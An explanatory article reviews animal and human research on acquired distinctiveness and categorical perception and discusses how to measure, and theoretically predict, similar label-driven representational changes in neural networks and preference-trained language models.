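# Acquired distinctiveness in neural networks: whether training labels sharpen internal boundaries, and what follows for preference-trained models

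## What is acquired distinctiveness, and what would it look like in a neural network?

Acquired distinctiveness is an increase in how different two stimuli seem to a learner after the learner has given them different responses or encountered them with different outcomes. Psychologists have studied it in animals and people since the 1940s. Neural networks also learn by attaching labels to inputs, which raises the question of whether this training moves their internal representations of two inputs apart when the labels differ and closer together when the labels match. The answer has some practical importance because developers tune language models on human judgements of which answers are better, and these judgements are a kind of label.

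### Lawrence's experiment

The term goes back to the psychologist Douglas Lawrence, who published the founding experiment in 1949. Lawrence trained some rats to tell black from white and others to tell a rough surface from a smooth one, rewarding them for choosing one stimulus over the other. He then moved the rats to a new task. *Categorical perception* (Goldstone and Hendrickson, 2009) gives the example of a task in which rats were rewarded for going left when the shapes were black and right when they were white. Rats that had learned to tell black from white did better at the new task than rats that had learned to tell rough from smooth.

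The result is interesting because the new task required a different response, so a habit carried over from the first task can't explain the head start. If the new task had again offered black on one side and white on the other, a rat that had learned to approach black could have had a head start even if the two colours had not become more different to it. But in the new task colour signalled a direction. On a white trial there was no black to approach, and on a black trial approaching black did not favour the left over the right, so the rat had to learn new movements. General practice can't explain the advantage either, because the rats from the rough/smooth task had also practised choosing between stimuli for a reward. That leaves some change in how the rats took in black and white.

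It is less clear what sort of change this is. In *An experimental test of the Lashley hypothesis of selective attention*, Johns (1960) describes Lawrence's own two-stage account. First, the relevant cues come to evoke an internal "mediating" process that makes them more distinctive. The animal then connects them with particular movements. When the task changes, the animal has to relearn only the movements. Johns also describes a 1950 follow-up in which twenty rats learned to go by colour and ignore chains hanging at the compartment entrances, while another twenty learned the reverse. Lawrence then gave both groups a task they could solve by either cue. When a later test set colour and chains against each other, the rats tended to follow the cue they had used before. Lawrence regarded this influence of past experience as "a relative rather than an all-or-none affair".

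The rats may instead have learned where to look. Kenneth Spence, a contemporary of Lawrence, stressed that an animal must learn to point its eyes at the right part of a display before it can learn anything else about the display. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an animal has learned where to look or has come to encode what it sees more distinctly. Networks are easier to study in this respect because researchers can examine their encoding directly.

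### Three effects on one set of squares

Suppose a learner sees sixteen squares that combine four sizes with four levels of brightness, numbered from 1 (darkest) to 4. Goldstone (1994) used this kind of set with human learners in *Influences of categorization on perceptual discrimination*. The learner must call levels 1 and 2 "B" and levels 3 and 4 "A", so the label boundary, where the label changes, lies between levels 2 and 3. Brightness is the relevant dimension, and size does not affect the label.

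Psychologists define the resulting effects in different ways. Goldstone defines acquired distinctiveness as greater sensitivity to the difference between two items that the learner puts in different categories, and acquired equivalence as lower sensitivity to the difference between two items in the same category. *Perceptual advantage for category-relevant perceptual dimensions* (Folstein, Palmeri and Gauthier, 2014) instead defines the effects by whole dimensions. Acquired distinctiveness is a stretching of the entire relevant dimension, acquired equivalence is a shrinking of the irrelevant one, and categorical perception is an extra, local stretch around the category boundary.

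The two vocabularies agree for most pairs but conflict for two squares of brightness 1 and 2. These squares share a label, so under the pairwise definition of acquired equivalence they should become harder to tell apart. But they also differ on the relevant dimension, and stretching that dimension should make them easier to tell apart. Goldstone never found a loss of discriminability between same-label pairs within a relevant dimension. It therefore helps to call greater discriminability along the whole of a dimension that the labels depend on "global stretching", and any extra discriminability close to the label boundary the "boundary effect". Acquired equivalence can then cover both kinds of loss, provided one states which pairs it concerns.

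For neighbouring squares, each effect by itself predicts the following changes:

| Effect of training | Brightness 2 and 3, same size (labels differ) | Brightness 1 and 2, same size (labels match) | Same brightness, different size (labels match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global stretching | easier to tell apart | easier, by as much | no change |
| Boundary effect | easier | no change | no change |
| Acquired equivalence on the irrelevant dimension | no change | no change | harder |
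| Acquired equivalence within a category | no change | harder | harder |

A learner may show more than one of these effects at once, and they then have to be separated by subtraction. Psychologists usually measure discriminability with d′, which allows for a person's general readiness to answer "different". Suppose that training raises d′ by 0.5 for the pair that straddles the boundary, by 0.3 for the brightness pairs on either side of it, and not at all for the size pairs. Then 0.3 of the boundary pair's gain is global stretching, and the remaining 0.2 is a boundary effect. Someone who tested only the boundary pair would attribute the whole 0.5 to the boundary.

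At its most extreme, a boundary effect would leave the learner with nothing but the label. Goldstone and Hendrickson give the mathematics for a listening test in which a person hears two sounds and then a third, and says which of the two the third one matches. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the person puts each of the two sounds in category A. If the person uses the categories and nothing else, the probability of a correct answer is

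P(correct) = [1 + (p₁ − p₂)²] / 2.

The formula gives one half, the same as guessing, for two sounds that always get the same label, and 1 for two sounds that always get different labels. Listeners usually do better than the formula predicts, so they must retain something of the sound besides its category.

### The same ideas in a network

A neural network computes its output in a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set by training, and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer, or hidden state. In a large language model, it contains thousands of numbers for each word or piece of a word. A label is the answer that the training data attach to an input, such as "A" for a bright square or "toxic" for an online comment. Training adjusts the weights to move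 the network's output towards the label.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This pretraining produces the base model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a few thousand comments labeled for toxicity.

Preference training starts from comparisons. A person, or sometimes another model, reads two responses to one prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected; the two together form a preference pair. A reward model is a network that learns from many such pairs to give each response a single score, r. Its usual training objective, the Bradley–Terry loss, is

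−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. Only the difference between the scores enters into it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses and the reward model scores them. Training shifts the policy towards responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the starting model.

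The analogy with the squares is a little strained here, because the squares have a fixed label boundary, whereas a preference pair only ranks two responses. A response that is preferred to a poor one may be rejected in favor of a better one, so there need not be a line separating preferred responses from rejected ones. For a reward model, global stretching along something like quality seems a more natural prediction. A boundary effect is more plausible where the training data do impose a line, as they may between requests a model should answer and requests it should refuse.

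### Measuring separation

Since a representation is a list of numbers, it is also a point in space, or equally an arrow (a vector) from the origin to that point. The plainest measure of how different two representations x and y are is the straight-line distance between them: take the difference in each coordinate, square the differences, add them up, and take the square root. Another is the angle between the two arrows,

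θ = arccos( x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) ),

where x·y is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The fraction inside the brackets is the cosine similarity. A third measure, the ratio of between-class to within-class distance, compares whole groups. In its simplest version one divides the distance between the average points of two classes by the typical distance between members of the same class.

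Four small vectors show how these measures can mislead. Let the first coordinate encode brightness and the second size. A dark small square is (1, 1), a dark large one (1, 3), a light small one (4, 1) and a light large one (4, 3), and the label depends on brightness. The averages of the two classes, (1, 2) and (4, 2), lie 3 apart. Squares of the same class lie 2 apart. The ratio is 1.5, and the angle between the two small squares is about 31 degrees. Simple changes to all four vectors then have these results:

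| Change to the vectors | Between classes | Within a class | Ratio | Angle between the small squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 31° |
| Double both coordinates | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 31° |
| Double brightness only | 6 | 2 | 3 | 19° |
| Halve size only | 3 | 1 | 3 | 19° |
| Add 10 to both coordinates | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 7° |

Doubling both coordinates moves the classes from 3 apart to 6 apart, but it doesn't sharpen the boundary between them, because the distances between squares with the same label also double. Many language models also rescale each vector to a standard size before the next layer uses it, which would cancel the doubling. A finding that two classes moved further apart after fine-tuning is therefore almost useless without the within-class distance.

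Angle ignores overall scale, but it depends on where the origin is. Adding 10 to every coordinate leaves the distances unchanged but cuts the angle from 31 degrees to 7. Doubling brightness instead cuts the angle to 19 degrees, even though the classes are better separated than before. Researchers can reduce this problem by subtracting the average vector before they compute angles.

The ratio works best of the three, but it cannot distinguish global stretching from acquired equivalence on the irrelevant dimension, which matters a good deal here. Doubling brightness (global stretching) and halving size (acquired equivalence) both bring the ratio to exactly 3, because the resulting sets of vectors differ only by a uniform scaling. If overall scale carries no meaning, only a further dimension that training should have left unchanged can show whether the relevant differences grew or the irrelevant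 ones shrank. The ratio also cannot reveal a boundary effect in this example, because that requires at least two brightness levels on one side of the boundary.

Distance in a network also differs from what psychologists measure in people. A person's d′ reflects the difference between two stimuli relative to the noise in that person's perception. A network usually produces the same activations each time it gets the same input, so any two distinct activation vectors are, in principle, perfectly distinguishable. Dividing the distance by the within-class spread is a rough substitute for dividing by noise. Fisher information, which measures how much a noisy response changes when the input changes slightly, is a closer match to d′.

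### The minimum evidence for an acquired effect

A wide gap between two classes after training may have been there from the start. In speech, the standard example, Goldstone and Hendrickson report that four-month-old infants are already more sensitive to acoustic differences in the same regions where adults are, and that languages may have settled on boundaries where hearing was already sharp. They also cite laboratory work in which training with arbitrary labels for artificial sounds produced the effect. The problem is worse for a pretrained language model, which has already been trained on a great deal of text by people who draw the distinctions in question. A test of acquired distinctiveness therefore needs, at a minimum, measurements of the same items at the same layer before and after training on the labels.

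That is still not enough, because training changes many things at once and might have increased all the distances. We also need a control boundary, which is a line through the same set of items across which no label changed. Distances between items should grow more across the label boundary than across the control boundary.

The experiment by Folstein and colleagues is a good model for both requirements. Twenty-two students judged whether pairs of artificial objects called Greebles were the same or different. The objects varied in shape and in the angle at which they moved. Over two sessions, ten students then learned to sort such objects by shape and twelve by motion. All of them then repeated the same/different test. The middle of the shape dimension was therefore a label boundary only for the shape group, and the middle of the motion dimension was one only for the motion group. None of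 the test objects appeared in training, so the students could not have memorized labels for them.

Sensitivity rose along the relevant dimension (p = 0.01) and did not change reliably along the irrelevant one (p = 0.68). Pairs across the middle improved no more than the rest (p = 0.84), which suggests global stretching without a boundary effect, though the study was too small to rule out a weak one. Pairs near the edges of the set were easier to tell apart than pairs across the middle both before and after training. Without the test before training, one might have concluded that learning the categories had blunted perception at the boundary.

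The design is easy to apply to networks. One can fine-tune two copies of a model on the same squares, one with brightness labels and the other with size labels, and compare both with the original. The gap at the middle of the brightness range should widen more in the copy trained on brightness labels. For a language model, the label might be toxicity and the control boundary the difference between formal and informal wording, as long as the toxic and non-toxic classes both contain the two styles in equal measure. Otherwise the control boundary would partly coincide with the label boundary.

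A network can learn labels very well without any change in its representations, so correct answers alone can't show acquired distinctiveness. This can happen when a developer freezes every layer except the output layer and trains only that one. People show something loosely similar. In a colour experiment that Goldstone and Hendrickson describe, the advantage for colours from different categories disappeared when participants had to do a verbal task at the same time. At least part of that advantage seems to come from names that people apply during the test, rather than from a lasting change in how they encode colour.

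The same caution applies to probes, which are small classifiers, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, that researchers fit to a network's representations to predict a label. In the table of four vectors, a freshly fitted probe scores 100 per cent in every row, including the row where nothing had changed, because some cut-off on brightness always divides dark from light. The problem is worse with real models, because a linear probe given 1,000 comments and representations of 4,000 numbers each can almost always fit any labels, even ones from coin tosses. Testing the probe on fresh comments removes that artefact, but high accuracy still shows only that the information is present. The probe may rely on one faint direction along which the classes differ by a tenth of a unit while they vary by tens of units along the others, and the base model may have had that direction all along. If a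 probe scores 98 per cent on the base model and 99 per cent after fine-tuning, the increase shows almost nothing about whether the classes moved apart, so researchers have to compare the distances.

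## What did experiments on animals and people find?

Lawrence's rats learned a new task faster when it used black and white, which they had already learned to tell apart. But these are only two points on a scale, so the experiment could not show whether the rats had become better at telling shades apart along the whole scale or only part of it. Later experimenters, most of whom tested people, used stimuli with several levels of each property. They broadly agree that people get better at seeing differences along a dimension they have had to use for sorting, but they disagree about much else, including whether the improvement is greater at the boundary between labels.

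### Two early results that conflict

In Goldstone's experiment, some people learned to sort the sixteen squares by brightness, others by size, and a control group did no sorting. Everyone then saw pairs of squares, either two neighbours from the grid or the same square twice, and said whether the two were identical in both size and brightness. Goldstone and Hendrickson report that people were more accurate along the entire dimension they had sorted by (global stretching) than the controls or the people who had sorted by the other dimension, and that their advantage was greatest for pairs that straddled the category boundary.

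The boundary effect was large by psychologists' usual standard, a Cohen's d above 0.8. Cohen's d divides a difference by the spread of the scores, and Folstein and colleagues put it at 1.11 for brightness and 0.82 for size. Goldstone also found one case of acquired equivalence on an irrelevant dimension. It appeared with "separable" dimensions such as size and brightness, which people can easily attend to one at a time, but not with "integral" dimensions such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, which people find hard to attend to separately.

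Livingston, Andrews and Harnad (1998), in *Categorical Perception Effects Induced by Category Learning*, reported nearly the reverse. They drew imaginary microbes that varied in hair length and head shape. Eight people learned to sort the microbes into "Gexes" and "Zofs", and eight others had no training. All sixteen then rated the similarity of 90 pairs on a nine-point scale. The trained people rated two Gexes, or two Zofs, as more alike than the untrained people did. The two groups did not differ reliably in how similar they rated a Gex and a Zof. A second experiment with the microbes and another with pictures of real objects gave the same pattern.

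Both dimensions were relevant to the sorting, because every Gex had shorter hairs than every Zof as well as a differently shaped head. The trained people therefore treated items as more alike along dimensions they had needed, which conflicts with Goldstone, who never found that effect.

One possible reason is that the two experiments measured different things. Livingston and colleagues chose similarity ratings because two objects can come to seem more alike even though a person can still tell them apart. That is a reasonable choice, but a person giving ratings might also think "these are both Gexes" and rate the difference as smaller for that reason.

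Livingston and colleagues also question an older result. In 1965 Cross, Lane and Sheppard taught four people to name circles by the size of a wedge cut out of them. All four were then best at telling apart circles on either side of a boundary between names. Livingston and colleagues repeated the experiment with six people, but made many separate slides of each wedge, whereas the original experimenters had shown the same four slides repeatedly. None of the six learned the names to the required standard, and none showed the boundary effect. Livingston and colleagues suspect that the four people in the original experiment had learned to recognize dust and scratches on the slides.

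### Shape and motion

Several studies of complex objects had failed to find Goldstone's boundary effect before Folstein and colleagues ran their Greeble experiment, perhaps because people could not separate the dimensions along which those objects varied. Shape and motion seemed better dimensions to test because different areas of the brain process them. The Greebles swept from side to side at angles between 18 and 72 degrees from the vertical. By the second training session, the shape group sorted 89 per cent of them correctly and the motion group 91 per cent. The same/different test contained 112 identical pairs and 336 pairs that differed by one step in either shape or motion.

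The choice of dimensions did not affect the results. Discrimination improved only along the relevant dimension, and by about as much for pairs away from the category boundary as for pairs across it. Pairs within a category did not become harder to tell apart.

Null results from 22 people deserve some suspicion, but the experiment was large enough to detect effects of the size Goldstone had reported. The experimenters calculated that 14 people would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting the smaller of Goldstone's two boundary effects, and that 17 would give them the same chance of detecting acquired equivalence. They could easily have missed a boundary effect half as large. The evidence for a gain on the relevant dimension is also a little weaker than it looks, since neither the motion group (p = 0.12) nor the shape group (p = 0.07) improved significantly by itself.

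Folstein and colleagues suggest that a boundary effect may be easier to produce when the stimuli don't vary in irrelevant ways. Wallraven and colleagues (2014), for example, found a strong effect when people sorted novel shapes that varied only along a single continuum. Faces also seem to produce the effect readily, but experiments on faces often use a single continuum too, so it is hard to tell whether the faces or the single continuum is responsible.

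### How reliable is each effect now?

De Leeuw and colleagues (2016) tried to explain the conflict with a much larger experiment, reported in *The Effects of Categorization on Perceptual Judgment are Robust across Different Assessment Tasks*. They analysed data from over 500 people, who saw cell-like shapes that varied in outline and tail length. Some learned to sort the shapes by one of these dimensions, and the rest had no training. Each person then took one of three tests: rating similarity, judging whether two shapes were the same or different, or picking which of two shapes matched one they had just seen.

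The results are Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. They favoured easier discrimination of pairs from different categories (92 to 1) and no loss of discrimination for pairs from the same category (13 to 1). They also favoured better discrimination along the relevant dimension (11 to 1) and, more weakly, worse discrimination along the irrelevant one (6 to 1). Training improved discrimination more for pairs that crossed the category boundary than for pairs that did not (72 to 1), as a boundary effect requires. The pattern did not depend on whether the test used ratings or discrimination, so the choice of test probably doesn't explain why Goldstone and Livingston disagreed.

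This is good evidence, with one weakness. The experimenters dropped 39 people who failed the sorting training, 38 of whom had been trying to sort by tail length. They did not filter the control group this way, so it presumably included people who were equally bad at seeing tail length. Some of the trained group's advantage along the relevant dimension may therefore have existed before training. This problem affects the boundary effect less, because that effect is a difference between two kinds of pair that the same people judged.

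The wider literature is less encouraging. *What have we learned about learned categorical perception*, a meta-analysis of 70 experiments with 4,627 participants, found that discrimination across category boundaries improved by an average of d = 0.48, while the average loss within categories was about zero. It also found strong evidence that experiments with positive results were more likely to be published, so 0.48 is probably too high. The figure also doesn't isolate the effect of the boundary, because better discrimination along the whole dimension would also make pairs that cross the boundary easier to tell apart. Experiments that used same/different judgements tended to find this general improvement on the relevant dimension.

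*A Preliminary P-Curve Meta-Analysis of Learned Categorical Perception Research* (Andrews, de Leeuw and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the published results could all be flukes by examining the distribution of 33 significant p-values. If there were no real effect, p-values below 0.05 would spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, whereas a real effect would make them cluster near zero, as these did. However, Andrews and colleagues estimated the average power of the experiments at only 62 per cent, which means that about four in ten would miss a real effect. It may therefore mean very little that one experiment finds stretching and another finds shrinking. In de Leeuw and colleagues' own data, one test taken alone seemed to show a gain on the relevant dimension and another seemed to show a loss on the irrelevant one, but they attributed the contrast to noise after the full analysis.

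*Distinguishing learned categorical perception from selective attention to a dimension*, by Andrews, de Leeuw and colleagues, raises the question of whether labels matter at all. People in the experiment saw "sunbursts" made of dots and lines. One group learned to sort them into two categories by the density of either the dots or the lines. The control group judged whether a sunburst had more or fewer dots (or lines) than a given number. Both tasks required attention to one dimension, but only the sorting task involved categories. Between these trials, both groups tried to pick the odd one out of four sunbursts shown together, and the differences became smaller as people improved.

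Across the 72 people in the analysis, discrimination improved along the relevant dimension but not reliably along the irrelevant one. Learning categories made no detectable difference, and the data favoured no special category effect by almost 8 to 1. But the people who learned categories averaged only 68 per cent correct on them, and poorly learned categories may have little effect on perception.

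Global stretching therefore has the strongest support of the three effects, though it may come from using a dimension rather than from the labels themselves. The boundary effect probably occurs under some conditions, but is likely smaller than Goldstone's experiment suggested. Acquired equivalence has the weakest support. Some evidence supports it on irrelevant dimensions, mainly with faces and simple shapes, but the average effect within categories is close to zero.

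### Stimuli that share an outcome

A separate line of research, mostly in animals, examines what happens when stimuli have the same consequence. Honey and Hall (1989) gave rats three cues. For some rats, cues B and C led to food and cue A led to nothing. For others, only B led to food. The experimenters then paired C with an electric shock and tested how much the rats feared A and B. Fear of C spread more to whichever cue had earlier led to the same outcome as C. This effect is called acquired equivalence, and it appeared without the rats having to make the same response to the cues.

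Hall, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Acquired Equivalence and Distinctiveness in Human Discrimination Learning*, found a similar effect in people and added a test of its cause. In one version, four geometrical figures, A to D, appeared in three stages:

| Group | Stage 1: what follows each figure | Stage 2: which key to press | Stage 3: test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | A and B: red; C and D: green | A and B: left; C and D: right | Which key for red? For green? |
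| Inconsistent | A and B: red; C and D: green | A and C: left; B and D: right | Which key for red? For green? |

The consistent group did better in the second stage. In the third stage, these people also tended to press left for red and right for green, although nobody had taught them a key for either colour. Seeing figure A in the second stage probably brought red to mind, so red became linked to the left key along with A. When B appeared, it would also have brought red to mind, which would have prompted them to press left.

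Pearce and Hall (1978) set out to demonstrate acquired distinctiveness in rats but found the opposite. They taught rats that one cue signalled a shock but that the same cue together with a second one did not. When the pair of cues later began to signal a shock, these rats learned the new relationship more slowly than rats first trained with different cues. Hall concluded that animals become slower to learn anything new about a cue once it reliably predicts what will follow.

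This finding doesn't refute acquired distinctiveness, because learning about a cue is different from telling it apart from another. In Honey and Hall's experiments, rats that had already tasted a flavour were slower to develop an aversion to it when it was paired with illness, but they distinguished it better from a similar flavour. Pearce and Hall's result does mean that the speed of learning on a later task, which Lawrence had relied on, is an unreliable measure of how distinct two stimuli have become.

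### Attention, association, perception and naming

Psychologists have proposed four main explanations for these results, and more than one may be correct.

One possibility is that learners come to pay attention to the dimension that has mattered. This attention should raise sensitivity along the whole dimension, with no extra increase at the boundary. Folstein and colleagues found this pattern. The sunburst experiment also suggests a role for attention, because a task that required attention but involved no categories worked as well as sorting.

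Hall and his co-workers also found direct evidence in an experiment in York. They showed 24 people two shades of red and two snowflake patterns, each followed by a nonsense syllable. For half the people, the two reds shared one syllable and the two snowflakes shared another. For the other half, the two reds had different syllables, and so did the two snowflakes. Everyone then had to learn whether to press the left or right key for each item. The experimenters paired each syllable equally often with both keys, so the syllables could not help. People who had seen the similar items with different syllables still learned faster (p = 0.035), presumably because they had learned to notice how those items differed.

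It remains unclear how attention changes with experience. Le Pelley and McLaren (2003) asked people to predict allergic reactions to foods and found that they later learned more about foods that had reliably predicted a reaction. Pearce and Hall had found the reverse in rats, which learned less about cues that had reliably predicted an outcome.

Another explanation, which goes back to the psychologist William James in 1890, is that two similar things become easier to tell apart when each brings something different to mind. Suppose that A and B have ten features each and share eight of them, or 80 per cent. Now suppose that each also brings to mind an associate with ten features of its own. If the two associates have nothing in common, the shared part falls to 8 features in 20, or 40 per cent. If A and B bring the same associate to mind, it rises to 18 in 20, or 90 per cent. The third stage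 of Hall and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence that this happens, at least when people are learning which response to make.

James's account explains the discrimination experiments much less convincingly. By the arithmetic above, it predicts that stimuli with the same label become harder to tell apart, but the average effect is about zero. It also cannot explain why people in the York experiment benefited from syllables that gave no clue to the right key.

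The most ambitious claim is that training changes perception itself. Rats can learn to see differences without any labels. Gibson and Walk (1956) hung shapes in the cages of young rats and found that the rats were later better at telling those shapes apart. For category learning, the best evidence comes from brain scans. Brain areas usually respond less to the second of two stimuli when they process it as a repeat of the first, which is called adaptation. Folstein and colleagues taught people to sort pictures of cars, then scanned them during a task that involved no sorting. Pairs that differed along the dimension used for sorting produced less adaptation in visual areas than pairs that differed along an irrelevant one, so those areas were apparently more sensitive to the relevant differences. The same group found that the perceptual advantage lasted for several days without further practice.

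Other brain studies don't settle whether language alters how people see colours or supplies a name that they then use. In their review of the statistics, Andrews and colleagues cite recordings of brain responses to newly learned colour categories. Some suggest that the change comes after perception, and others suggest that it does not. Goldstone and Hendrickson report that the advantage for colours from different categories is stronger in the left half of the adult brain, which handles most language, but stronger in the right half in infants who cannot yet speak. In toddlers, it moves to the left half for colours whose names they know. Language therefore seems to affect how the brain handles colour.

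The last explanation is that people are inclined to call two things different when they have different names. Foroni and Rothbart (2011) showed people silhouettes of bodies ranging from very thin to very heavy and asked how similar they were. When the experimenters added labels, people rated silhouettes with the same label as more alike and those with different labels as less alike. These shifts were larger with stronger labels, and were presumably changes in judgment rather than eyesight.

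Objective tests reduce this problem but do not remove it. In its simplest form, the sensitivity measure is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the proportion of different pairs that a person correctly calls different, F is the proportion of identical pairs that the person wrongly calls different, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Suppose that H is 50 per cent and F is 20 per cent, which gives a d′ of 0.84. The person then starts to answer "different" whenever the two names differ. This raises H to, say, 70 per cent for pairs that cross the boundary. It leaves F unchanged as long as the person gives a repeated stimulus the same name both times. The d′ for those pairs rises to 1.37, although the person sees nothing better than before.

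Naming can therefore mimic a boundary effect even in a same/different test. It explains global stretching less easily, because names don't help people tell apart two squares that are both called "B". In the colour experiment, a verbal task removed the advantage across categories but a similar spatial task did not, which is good evidence of silent naming. Published results may also reflect a naming bias. Andrews and colleagues estimated the statistical power of experiments at 79 per cent for those with subjective ratings and 52 per cent for those with objective tests, which would fit if ratings picked up an extra effect of names. Both estimates are very uncertain, though, and de Leeuw and colleagues found no such difference when they compared the tests directly.

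### Which explanations have a counterpart in a network?

Attention to a dimension has a close counterpart in neural networks. If a network can use brightness to predict the label, training can increase the weights that carry brightness forward, which makes every difference in brightness larger in the hidden state. (Language models also have a mechanism called attention, which moves information between words. It is different, but it could contribute to this effect.) A rat can also learn to look at the right part of a display, but this simpler kind of attention has no counterpart in a network that receives the whole input every time.

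James's account applies surprisingly well to neural networks, perhaps better than it does to human perception. A network that has learned to label squares must compute something close to the label before it produces its output. That result becomes part of the hidden state in the later layers, so squares with the same label share it. Items with the same label should then move closer together and items with different labels should move apart, as in the arithmetic of shared features. A network might therefore show strong acquired equivalence within categories even though people on average do not.

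In a neural network, the closest counterpart to a change in perception is a change in the early layers, which process the input before the network computes the label. Researchers can look for such a change by comparing each layer before and after training. This is far easier than using a brain scan to tell whether a change came before or after perception. The slowing of later learning that Pearce and Hall described is harder to match to a change in a network, because ordinary training has no setting that makes a network learn more slowly about one familiar cue.

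Naming bias cannot affect measured distances between hidden states, because the network does not judge similarity when researchers take those measurements. It could affect the results if researchers instead asked a language model to rate how similar two texts are. The model might give a low rating simply because it would call one text toxic and the other not.

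## Why would learning labels stretch a representation near the boundary?

The evidence for a boundary effect in people is mixed, but for neural networks there is also a mathematical reason to expect one. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) argues that a network that predicts labels as well as possible should be most sensitive to small changes in its input near the label boundary. The argument holds only if the network has some internal noise and training changes the representation itself. Neither is guaranteed when developers fine-tune a model lightly.

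### From a smaller loss to more information

Suppose that squares vary in brightness, x, and belong to two equally common categories, A and B. Brightness is normally distributed within each category, with a mean of +1 for A, a mean of −1 for B, and a variance of 1 for both. The categories overlap, so a square of brightness 0.5 is usually an A but sometimes a B.

The usual loss for learning labels is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 3.3 bits. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that the average loss is the sum of three terms:

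average loss = H(Y|S) + [I(Y;S) − I(Y;R)] + readout error.

Y is the label, S is the input, and R is the activity of the last layer before the output. H(Y|S) is the uncertainty about the label that remains when the input is known exactly. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The bracket is therefore the information about the label that the network loses between S and R. It can't be negative, because processing an input cannot add information about its label. The readout error measures how far the output probabilities are from the best ones computable from R.

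In the example, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty before one sees the square, and the brightness removes about 0.49 bits on average. The remaining uncertainty, H(Y|S), is about 0.51 bits, and no network can get its average loss below that. If the last hidden layer keeps only 0.40 of the 0.49 bits, the loss is at least 0.60 bits, however good the readout is. Training can't change H(Y|S), so the hidden layers can help only by keeping more information about the label.

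### Where sensitivity is worth most

The boundary becomes relevant once we account for noise. If activations are slightly noisy, two squares of nearly equal brightness can produce the same activity, and the network then cannot tell them apart. The Fisher information of the activity, F_code(x), measures how well the activity distinguishes x from nearby values. Any unbiased estimate of x from the activity has a variance of at least 1/F_code(x). If F_code(x) is 100, for example, the standard deviation of the estimate is at least 0.1.

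Confusing two nearby squares matters only if they differ in how likely they are to be an A. A second quantity, the categorical Fisher information F_cat(x), measures how quickly the label probabilities change with x. For two categories, with p(x) the probability of A, it is

F_cat(x) = p′(x)² / [p(x)(1 − p(x))].

For a wide layer with little noise, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal derive the approximation

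I(Y;R) ≈ I(Y;X) − ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] P(x) dx,

where P(x) is how common each x is, and the information is in natural units. The integral is the cost of noise. The network can reduce it most by being sensitive where F_cat is large.

Without a limit, the best representation would be extremely sensitive everywhere. Suppose, then, that it can carry only a fixed amount of information about x, which amounts to fixing the average logarithm of F_code. Suppose also that F_cat is 1.00 for half the squares and 0.07 for the other half. If F_code is 10 for both halves, the loss is 0.027. Raising F_code to 38 for the first half and lowering it to 2.7 for the second keeps the amount of information the same and halves the loss to 0.013. In this case the best F_code is proportional to F_cat.

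For the two overlapping categories, the ratio of the normal curves at brightness x is e²ˣ, which gives p(x) = σ(2x). The slope of this curve is 2p(1 − p), so F_cat = 4p(1 − p). Discriminability, d′, for a small fixed step in x grows with the square root of Fisher information, so the square root of F_cat gives the relative stretching:

| Brightness x | Probability of A | F_cat | Relative stretching |
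|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (boundary) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The stretching decreases gradually with distance from the boundary. Two squares at −0.5 and +0.5 end up 0.96 apart in the stretched space, two at 0.5 and 1.5 end up 0.65 apart, and two at 1.5 and 2.5 end up 0.28 apart.

These numbers depend on the chosen limit. If the total length of the stretched line is fixed instead, the best stretching also depends on how common each brightness is, and the first three values become 1, 0.73 and 0.33. Stretching peaks at the boundary under both limits, but the exact profile is not a firm prediction.

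The theory doesn't predict the overall scale of the stretching either. Suppose the stretching was 1 everywhere before training. Afterwards it might be 3.0, 1.9 and 0.8 at brightness 0, 1 and 2. That would look much like Goldstone's result, with gains over most of the dimension and the largest gain at the boundary. It could just as well be 1, 0.65 and 0.27, which would look more like the shrinking within categories that Livingston and colleagues found. The theory fits both patterns, so it can't settle which one a network should resemble.

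The theory predicts that a network with limited sensitivity should become less sensitive to irrelevant dimensions. If the squares also vary in size, but size doesn't affect their category, F_cat becomes a matrix with an entry for each pair of dimensions. For two categories, this matrix is non-zero in only one direction at each point, the direction in which the probability of A changes fastest. Sensitivity to size therefore doesn't help the network tell the categories apart. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 32 units, on three overlapping categories in a plane. It became most sensitive at the boundaries, in the direction across them. It became relatively less sensitive along the boundaries, except where all three categories met.

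### Why the peak may miss the boundary

In the example, the peak of F_cat falls exactly on the boundary because the two categories have the same variance. For two categories in general,

F_cat(x) = p(1 − p) × (slope of the log odds)²,

where the log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is always largest at the boundary. With equal variances the log odds are 2x, a straight line, so the other factor is constant. With unequal variances the log odds follow a curve, which near the boundary gets steeper towards the wider category. This pulls the peak in that direction.

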